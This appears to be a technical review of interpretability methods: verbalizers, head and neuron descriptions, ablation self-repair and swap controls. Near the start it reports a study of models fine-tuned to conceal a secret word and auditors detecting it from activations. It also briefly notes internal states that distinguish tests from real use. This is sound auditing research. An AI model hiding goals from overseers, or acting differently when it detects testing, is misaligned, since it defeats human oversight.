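The best evidence against text inversion comes from holding the text fixed and changing the subject model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had been fine-tuned, with other researchers' method, to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They ran all the copies on the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word, and described the activation at every position with the verbalizer that Anthropic had released for the original model.

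Across the user's message and the chat formatting, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Reconstructing the input text cannot explain this difference, because that text was identical for all three copies. The verbalizer had not learned the secret words in training either, because it was trained only on the original model.

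This result also counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that a verbalizer may need the same training data as its subject model. But the two experiments involve very different information. The secret-word models learned to hint at one common English word in every conversation, so all their activations probably contain a trace of that word. A favourite food is one fact among hundreds, and the subject model need not represent it until a question makes it relevant. A verbalizer may therefore detect a strong, constant influence on a model but not a particular fact the model has stored.

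### Better answers from descriptions than from the text

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the text-only control on questions that the subject model finds hard. Qwen3-8B had to judge the age group of blog authors, the period when a prose passage was written, and the native language of students writing in English. After removing documents that gave away the answer, they asked each question in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight random positions in it. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the documents.

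The descriptions beat the original document, which they could not have done if the verbalizer had only rebuilt the text and answered as Qwen would. Bazzani and Mossing take the result as evidence of latent knowledge, which the model uses to predict text but can't or won't report when asked.

However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate using the input text than Qwen was using the descriptions. The descriptions therefore gave researchers information missing from Qwen's output, but nothing that a more capable model couldn't find in the text.

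The advantage may also come from the verbalizer's training before reconstruction, when it learned to imitate short text analyses written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It may have learned from them to profile writers, then done the same with text it had partly rebuilt. One could test this by training a copy of Qwen to write the same analyses from the text itself and checking whether its analyses help as much as the descriptions do. Qwen also read eight samples for each position, or 32 to 64 descriptions per document, which would have helped it discount errors in any one of them.

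Descriptions have been less useful for explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. They removed the mark to determine whether Qwen's wrong answer depended on it, and tested whether a description of the activation at the last square could reveal that dependence. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of reinforcement learning. They also cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than a reader of the transcript did.

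### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description that draws on the activation may be false. Two papers from October 2026 argue that natural language autoencoders are especially prone to producing such descriptions because their training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* divides a description into identifying clauses, which pick out the activation, and characterizing clauses, which state what it does. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is preparing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right region of activation space from the first clause alone, in which case the second could be missing or false without affecting the score.

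The reward depends only on the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it can favour a false description. Suppose the activation is (10, 2), a true description produces the reconstruction (8, 2), and a false one produces (9, 2). The squared errors are 4 and 1, so training favours the false description.

A description can also score well without making any claim about what the model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input text instead of a description, and it explained 64% of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that received the activations at the same 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. The training objective rewards this copying, which is a form of text inversion.

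An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï reports, gives the clearest sign that reconstruction doesn't select for truth. They started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, 68% and 70%. A language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims plausible, but only 0.7% of the other's. The judge may have been too strict, since 7.6% is very low, but that would not explain why two autoencoders with a tenfold difference in plausibility reconstruct almost equally well.

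Denamganaï's own measurements suggest why the reconstructor is so insensitive to a single false claim. The reconstruction of a true description typically misses the activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Two small errors at right angles combine roughly as the sides of a right triangle do, so the new error is

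√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

This fits Denamganaï's finding that descriptions with one false claim raised the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true.

True descriptions beat versions with one false claim 60.2% of the time, which still hints at a slight preference for truth, since swapping words without deliberately changing a claim gave success rates between 48% and 51%. However, all of the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model plans or intends, where a verbalizer would be most useful.

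Such claims need a test that can prove them wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the example of a question asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature for Texas that became active before Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in finding the capital, the answer would probably have stayed the same. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from the question to the answer. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from either phrase, both would receive the same score.

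The paper proposes using the reconstructor to set up such interventions. A researcher edits the characterizing clause and compares the reconstructions before and after the edit. If they are the same, the score is not evidence for the clause. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the residual stream and check whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

Even a successful intervention may not show whether a description's wording is accurate. When Anthropic's researchers made test conversations more realistic, descriptions that mentioned being tested became less common, as expected. This shows that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could equally be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting, because the same edits would affect all of these.

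### Invented details

Confabulations tend to get the theme right and the specifics wrong. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's examples, the input text is an announcement from a university's Korean language programme that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize. The description correctly mentions an event that promotes Korean at an American university, but places it at UC Berkeley in one phrase and at Loyola Chicago in another.

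False claims about the input text did not become rarer during Anthropic's reinforcement learning. To see how such claims affect the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any particular claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that one would expect the same order if the reconstructor measured closeness of topic instead of truth.

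Anthropic's rate stayed flat, but in Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder, the share of claims the judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The two findings may not conflict, because the models and judging methods differ, but neither is evidence that longer training makes descriptions more truthful.

Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method. Its researchers also consider a claim more reliable if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. In the Korean example, "Korean language event" would probably pass this test and the names of the universities would not. Checking for repetition won't reveal an error that all the descriptions share, such as a plausible guess that the verbalizer produces whenever it detects the same topic.

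Checking for repetition also takes more descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues tested how often an auditor who reads descriptions at only 5% of positions would find the hidden word. When they chose the positions based on the structure of the chat, the auditor found one relevant description in 96% of the cases where reading every position would have found one. This fell to 57% when they required three relevant descriptions.

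Training can reduce false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the text and with sampled continuations of it. When they used this reward from the start, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, its description of the Korean announcement referred to an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they used the reward only for the last 50 training steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness. But the reward did not assess claims about the model's inner state, so this training gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

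### Descriptions written from example texts

To produce a head description like those of Neo and colleagues, a describer receives example texts, each labelled active or inactive, but no activations. It already has the text, so text inversion is not a problem. The corresponding risk is that it describes what the texts have in common and makes little use of the labels, the only information that comes from the head.

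Shuffling the labels would test whether a description reports the head's activity or only the input text, much as inserting an activation from another input does for a verbalizer. GPT-4 would write a second description from the same texts, with "active" and "inactive" assigned at random. If the second description predicted the head's activity on new prompts as well as the first did, the first would contain nothing specific to the head. Neo and colleagues did not report this control.

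The describer's own knowledge can also influence a head description. A language model that has to find a pattern will often supply a plausible one, as GPT-4o did when it described patterns in the MAPS lists that human readers could not see. The cross-family control is much easier to run here than with activations, because every language model can read the example texts. Two describers from different families could describe the head from the same labelled texts, and any claim that only one made would need further testing.

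The difference between identifying and explaining applies fully to attention heads. Take the description "active in phrases such as 'as early as', where it helps the model to express a range". The first half predicts when the head is active, and new prompts can show that it is wrong. The second half makes no further prediction about activity, so the description can score well on new prompts even if the second half is wrong. Ablating the head or changing its output could test the second half.

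Invented details can be easier to detect in head descriptions than in descriptions of activations, because a false detail can make a head description fail on new texts but barely affects the reconstruction of an activation. If GPT-4 had added "only in sports reports" to a head description, the first financial report that activated the head would have contradicted it. Detection depends on the choice of test prompts, however, and a set drawn entirely from sports reports would not reveal the error.

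## Whether one description fits one head

Researchers call a head with several unrelated behaviours polysemantic. A description that names only one of those behaviours can be accurate and still mislead, because a reader will expect the head to be inactive on texts that trigger the others.

Such heads may be common. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, nearly all of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B spread their attention over several kinds of operation. The most detailed evidence, though, comes from four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared their behaviour on a broad sample of text with what a narrow task would suggest.

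One of the four heads seems to fit a short description. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", a word with the same vowel sound, and then promotes another line break. It works like an induction head that matches sounds instead of exact words. The other three heads are harder to describe.

### Three behaviours in one head

Earlier work had described one early-layer head as measuring line width. It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model track how many characters a line contains. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours in its attention patterns. The model's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours accounted for most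 of the examples they examined.

Tokens that look different to a person could produce similar vectors inside the head, so the three behaviours might be a single one. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs on strongly attended pairs and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots.

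A head can combine unrelated behaviours in a form that later layers can separate, because its output has many dimensions and it can write the result of each behaviour in a different direction. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. An accurate description of the line-width head might therefore be a list of three sentences, each with its own conditions. Luger and colleagues suggest testing such a list by building three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether together they reproduce the original, but they have not yet done this.

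Even the list would need a correction, because when the researchers changed the year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions, which split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, had shown this limit.

A small test could easily miss the error too. If someone checks the description "joins the two parts of a year from 1000 to 1999" on ten years drawn at random, there is an 88% chance that none of them is later than 1986. Ordinary text mentions the 1990s much more often than the 1090s, so testing on it should expose the error sooner, if the tester looks at which years fail.

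Earlier work had found that the next head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it is most active contains such a question. It also helps pick a label when the model classifies the sentiment of a text, and it is active in dialogues between two speakers. In every case it seems to copy something the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The features involved differ completely between cases, yet the plots show one continuous cloud with no clusters.

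Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head does only one thing, but they are not fully convinced. They had no description precise enough to check against every example, and almost any head does "one thing" if the description is vague enough. For example, "copies relevant content" covers all the cases they found, but it would probably cover many other heads too.

### A rule that works on constructed sentences

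The strongest attention in the last of the four heads, which is in the middle layers, was mostly between names of places, people and teams. The head seemed to attend to names that did not belong together, rather than simply linking teams with their players. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In a sentence the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid.

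To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would do this in about 20%.

The rule also appears in the head's QK circuit. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the mean similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore attends more to the foreign city because it gives lower scores to the country's own cities.

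This is strong evidence for a real mechanism, but not a full description of the head. When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text with the rule in mind, they found some examples that had nothing to do with places and others where the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

A description of this rule would therefore get 98% on one test and an unknown, probably much lower, score on another. The better result comes from sentences written to fit the rule. A describer that makes up its own test cases could easily stop there, since its sentences would be about the behaviour it had already guessed. (Context also weakened the match between MAPS scores and what heads did on real prompts.)

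One of the confusing examples can be explained, but not from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head attends from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes features for Zambia into the residual stream at the position of the "a". The later head responds to those features.

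Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country. The attention to "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast", but fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so a country that matches the text does seem to suppress attention. But 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so something about "Ivory Coast" besides not being Zambia must account for much of the difference.

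A correct description of this head would have to refer to what the residual stream contains at a position rather than the word there. Neo and colleagues gave GPT-4 only labelled text, so it could not have found such a description. Testing the description would also require reading the stream, for example with a linear probe or a feature. Descriptions of heads in the middle layers may therefore depend on reliable descriptions of activations.

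### Patterns that depend on the examples

A describer normally sees only a few texts, usually the ones that activate the unit most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that these texts can be misleading. They found the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's last layer in each of several collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described people pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but unrelated description of the same neuron.

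The other neurons they examined behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections. The researchers also had two people look for a pattern in the top ten sentences for neurons and for random directions, and in sets of ten random sentences. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

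The result for random directions is the most damaging. Similar sentences have similar vectors in BERT, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction change with the collection. A readable pattern among the top examples is therefore almost guaranteed, and is poor evidence that the unit detects that pattern.

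Neo and colleagues argue that their method may avoid this illusion, partly because a next-token neuron should promote the same token in any context. This is a reason to expect consistent behavior from the neuron, but not necessarily from the heads that feed it. Neo and colleagues also left weaker activations of these neurons for future work.

Weaker activations can account for most of what a unit does. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 10 on one token in 10,000, when it completes a web address, and a vector of length 3 on one token in 100, when it copies a name. In a million tokens, the 100 strongest activations all come from web addresses, although the head copies names 100 times as often. A describer given only the top 20 examples will say that the head completes web addresses. The answer-selection head in Haiku is a real example. Researchers already knew it for its role in multiple-choice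 questions, but its top examples include none of them.

### Tests of neuron explanations

The standard demonstration that a high-scoring explanation can still be inaccurate comes from a study of neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of Bills and colleagues' explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such explanations, while OpenAI reported just over 1,000.

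The researchers tested each explanation in both directions. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on a sentence that began with "Thursday" and active on a sentence about Philadelphia.

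These explanations had scored well because the original test seldom included texts on which they were wrong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does. Otherwise, the wrong explanation scores as well as the right one. Across the 300 neurons, the original and new scores had a slight negative correlation (−0.1).

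Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. In one kind of test, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" while selected neurons are set to the values they would have for the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer "2001". Except on tasks involving numbers, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the relevant words did far better, so the first layers contained suitable neurons that the explanations had not identified. AxBench later found similar results for sparse-autoencoder features.

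Some of the errors come from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear exactly what "pizza and related food items" includes. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead. Hayes and colleagues took this approach by having Claude write programs for attention heads, but the best program for a head was often one written for another head.

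Later work has not removed the doubt about scores. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* cites two 2026 papers as evidence that automatic methods generate plausible explanations even for random features, so it does not treat its own high scores as proof that the units it describes are meaningful. Nobody appears to have run Huang and colleagues' two tests on plain-English descriptions of whole heads.

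### When the model compensates for an ablation

Ablation is the usual way to test whether the model depends on a head, but it can make a true description look false. Suppose a description correctly states that a head promotes a name from earlier in the text. If a researcher removes the head, the model may still produce the name because other parts of the model make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated a whole attention layer, another compensated.

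Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compare two changes in the score that the model gives to the correct next token:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the final score after the ablation. ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the ablation shows less than half of what the head contributes.

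In several model families, when many of the heads in later layers were removed, other parts of the model partly compensated. The amount of this self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect on the output had no clear relationship with the effect of removing them.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from layer normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains:

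Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S and S′ are the numbers the normalization layer divides by before and after the ablation. If S/S′ is 1.02, the original score is 10 and the head added 0.5, then the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The measured drop is almost 40% smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other head's or neuron's output has changed in response. Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, is especially prone to this. Neo and colleagues used it, as did Elhelo and Geva.

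The best-known case of heads compensating for other heads is in GPT-2 Small. Three heads help copy "Mary" to the end of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is 2.57 with all heads intact and changes by only 0.28 when those three are removed. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

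Larger groups of heads behave similarly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier text. The rest of the model made up for part of the loss, 0.97 logits (the unit of the scores that a model gives to tokens). About half of this, 0.51 logits, came from other heads and MLP layers adding more to the answer's score. Some of the rest came from heads that normally lower that score and lowered it less once the answer was weaker.

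Researchers disagree about what the backup heads are doing before the ablation. Gong and colleagues treat them as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, these units push against the main signal all the time, and removing the signal removes the reason for the push. They test this by weakening the signal gradually instead of deleting it:

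E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much a unit helps the model's answer, and λ is the strength of the main signal, with 1 for normal and 0 for absent. If E = own + γλ, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1.5 contributes −0.5 when the signal is normal, 0.25 at half strength and 1 when the signal is absent. These three values lie on one straight line, but someone who compared only the first and last would think that an opposing unit had turned into a backup.

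In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 units followed such a line, and lines fitted at three strengths predicted the values at strengths in between fairly well. Most of the evidence concerns MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for heads comes from the GPT-2 Small example, where seven of the ten heads they could test fit the equation, all with a negative γ.

The disagreement affects what a description should contain. A dormant backup head would do nothing that could be described until something else broke. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the head opposes the others in every run, so one could test the description "pushes against the name that other heads promote" on the intact model.

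An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against a description, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing head. But a researcher who defends a description this way should find the parts that compensate and remove them together with the head. Gong and colleagues look for such parts by ranking heads according to how much more their removal matters once the main heads are gone. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

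Polysemantic heads make ablations hard to interpret even when no other component compensates for the removed head. Removing the line-width head would affect line breaks, years and long words together. In such cases, an ablation can show that the head matters but not which of its functions matters, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out.

### Describing smaller units

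The usual response to these problems is to describe smaller units instead of whole heads. In 2024, researchers used attention-output features to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined outputs of each layer's heads. Each feature is a direction with a separate portion for each head, and the length of that portion indicates how strongly the head writes the feature. For each head, they examined the ten features with the longest portions for that head.

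All ten features were related in only 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two unrelated features, and four had features that fell into exactly two groups. More than 90% of the heads therefore seemed to do at least two things. One head in layer 10 copied numbers and completed web addresses, and ablating it made the model worse at both. Ten features are a small sample, so even the 14 heads may have other behaviours.

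A feature in a head's output does not explain where the head attends. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of much narrower heads, only a few of which are active at any token. Each narrow head writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace 12 ordinary heads, with 64 active at a time. One predicts "you" in a phrase that has appeared before, and another produces abbreviations in parentheses.

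About a quarter of the units draw on several of the original heads. The unit for "you" is split almost equally between two heads in the same layer. A correct description of that unit would cover only part of what each head does and wouldn't distinguish one head from the other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights into parts and finds that interpretable parts of an attention layer usually span several heads.

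Other methods keep the original head but look at individual channels within it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start with a head's attention from one token to another on one prompt. They split the head's QK circuit into singular directions and look for what earlier parts of the model wrote along each one. They then remove these contributions, largest first, until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention, and a language model describes each signal from other texts in which it is strong. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* describes the three strongest singular directions of each head in Llama 3.2-1B, without starting from a particular prompt.

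These are the main scores:

| Unit | Subject model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow head in He and colleagues' method | Pythia-160M | Better in 6 layer-by-layer comparisons, worse in 3, no clear difference in 15 | Sparse-autoencoder features |
| Signal | GPT-2 Small | Median accuracy 0.70; 63% interpretable | 0.76 for sparse-autoencoder features |
| Signal | Pythia-160M | Median accuracy 0.65; 50% interpretable | Same |
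| Signal | Gemma-2 2B | Median accuracy 0.60; 31% interpretable | Same |
| Singular direction | Llama 3.2-1B | F1 of 0.67 to 1.00 in the examples shown; many others at zero | 0.143 for random predictions |

"Interpretable" is a low standard in Franco and colleagues' results. It means that a judge model accepted the description significantly more often on texts where the signal is strong than on random texts. For Gemma, the median recall was 0.80 and the median precision was 0.58. If the test used equal numbers of strong and random texts, the judge must have accepted a typical description on more than half of the random ones. Many of these descriptions are probably too broad.

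The examples of singular directions show why one name per head is not enough. In one head, a pair of directions links words about festivals with months and holidays, so that a later "pumpkin" attends to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's strength to zero weakened this attention, as expected from the description. Another pair in the same head responds to phrases about places, such as "from" followed by a location. But these are selected examples, and the many scores of zero suggest that text descriptions fit some directions better than others.

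### What a smaller unit leaves out

A head is a fixed part of the model, so different researchers can remove the same one and compare results. The features and narrow heads come from a second model trained to imitate the first, and another training run may divide the layer differently. A description that fits the second model may therefore be wrong about the original.

Dividing a head can also hide a simple behaviour. Luger and colleagues point out that units writing along a single direction split behaviours such as copying into many pieces. The units listed by He and colleagues include separate ones for repeating last names, abbreviations and the fragment "ve". Each label is accurate, but no unit has the description that would cover all of them, "finds an earlier occurrence and repeats what came next". Dividing the head also hardly simplifies the QK side, because each narrow head still uses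 full-size queries and keys, which it shares with 63 others in Pythia-160M.

Signals have a different limitation. Franco and colleagues trace them on one prompt at a time, so a signal's description explains why a head attended somewhere on that prompt but doesn't predict what the head will do on other prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the same heads received different signals when the two names in the sentence changed places. Sentences translated into other languages often involved the same heads but different signals. A description of the head would have to explain what these signals have in common.

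One compromise is to describe a head with a list of behaviours, which would keep the head as the unit of description. This could work for the line-width head, whose three behaviours are distinct and easy to name. Nobody yet knows how long the list would be for the head that attends to what does not belong.

### Scoring a head with another head's description

Whatever the unit, a score for its description means little until one knows what a wrong description would get. A swap control measures this. Researchers score a head with its own description, score it again with descriptions written for other heads, and take the difference:

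gain = score with own description − average score with other heads' descriptions

Suppose a head's own description scores 0.62 and nine descriptions borrowed from other heads average 0.58. Then only 0.04 of the score is specific to the head. The rest comes from guessing, cues in the test prompts, or content that all the descriptions share. Neo and colleagues' mean of 0.575 would be a modest success if borrowed descriptions averaged 0.50, but close to a failure if they averaged 0.57.

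A description borrowed from another head is a better comparison than no description because it has the same length, style and apparent confidence as the head's own. The difficulty of the test depends on which head the description comes from. A description of a head that completes web addresses is easy to beat on prompts about rankings. Neo and colleagues' two heads for the word "number", one for rankings and one for identifiers, would make a much harder test, because each description ought to fail on the other head's prompts.

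Huang and colleagues came closest to this control, but they tested neurons instead of attention heads. When they paired explanations with random neurons from a given layer, the F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.00. So the explanations were far from accurate but contained information about their own neurons. The margin depended heavily on the scoring method. When they fitted a linear probe to 16 neurons instead of reading one directly, neurons with matching explanations scored 0.73 and random ones 0.69. A probe that combines 16 neurons could find the concept in almost any set of them.

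Gong and colleagues ran a similar control on heads, but without descriptions. They replaced the three name-copying heads with other sets of three that did about as much damage when removed. The backups then ranked no better than chance, at 0.40 compared with 0.94 for the original three, so their recovery depended on which heads were missing and not just on how much damage the removal did. Franco and colleagues change the texts and keep the description. This catches descriptions that fit everything, but not ones that fit another signal equally well. Denamganaï swapped descriptions between activations rather than heads. No study of plain-English head descriptions seems to have included a swap.

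A small gain would not always mean that a description is bad. The main name-copying heads and their backups do similar work, so their descriptions should be nearly interchangeable. Similarly, a description of the unit for "you" would fit either of the heads that share it. Researchers could distinguish these cases from vague descriptions by comparing the heads' activity directly. One description is correct for two heads that are active on the same texts and write similar vectors, but it is too vague if the heads behave differently and it still scores the same on both.

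Even a large gain doesn't show that the description is complete. On prompts about years, "joins the two parts of a year" would beat almost any description borrowed from another head, but it would still omit what the line-width head does with line breaks and long words. To find such omissions, the test has to sample broadly from texts on which the head is active, weakly as well as strongly, and count how many the description covers.
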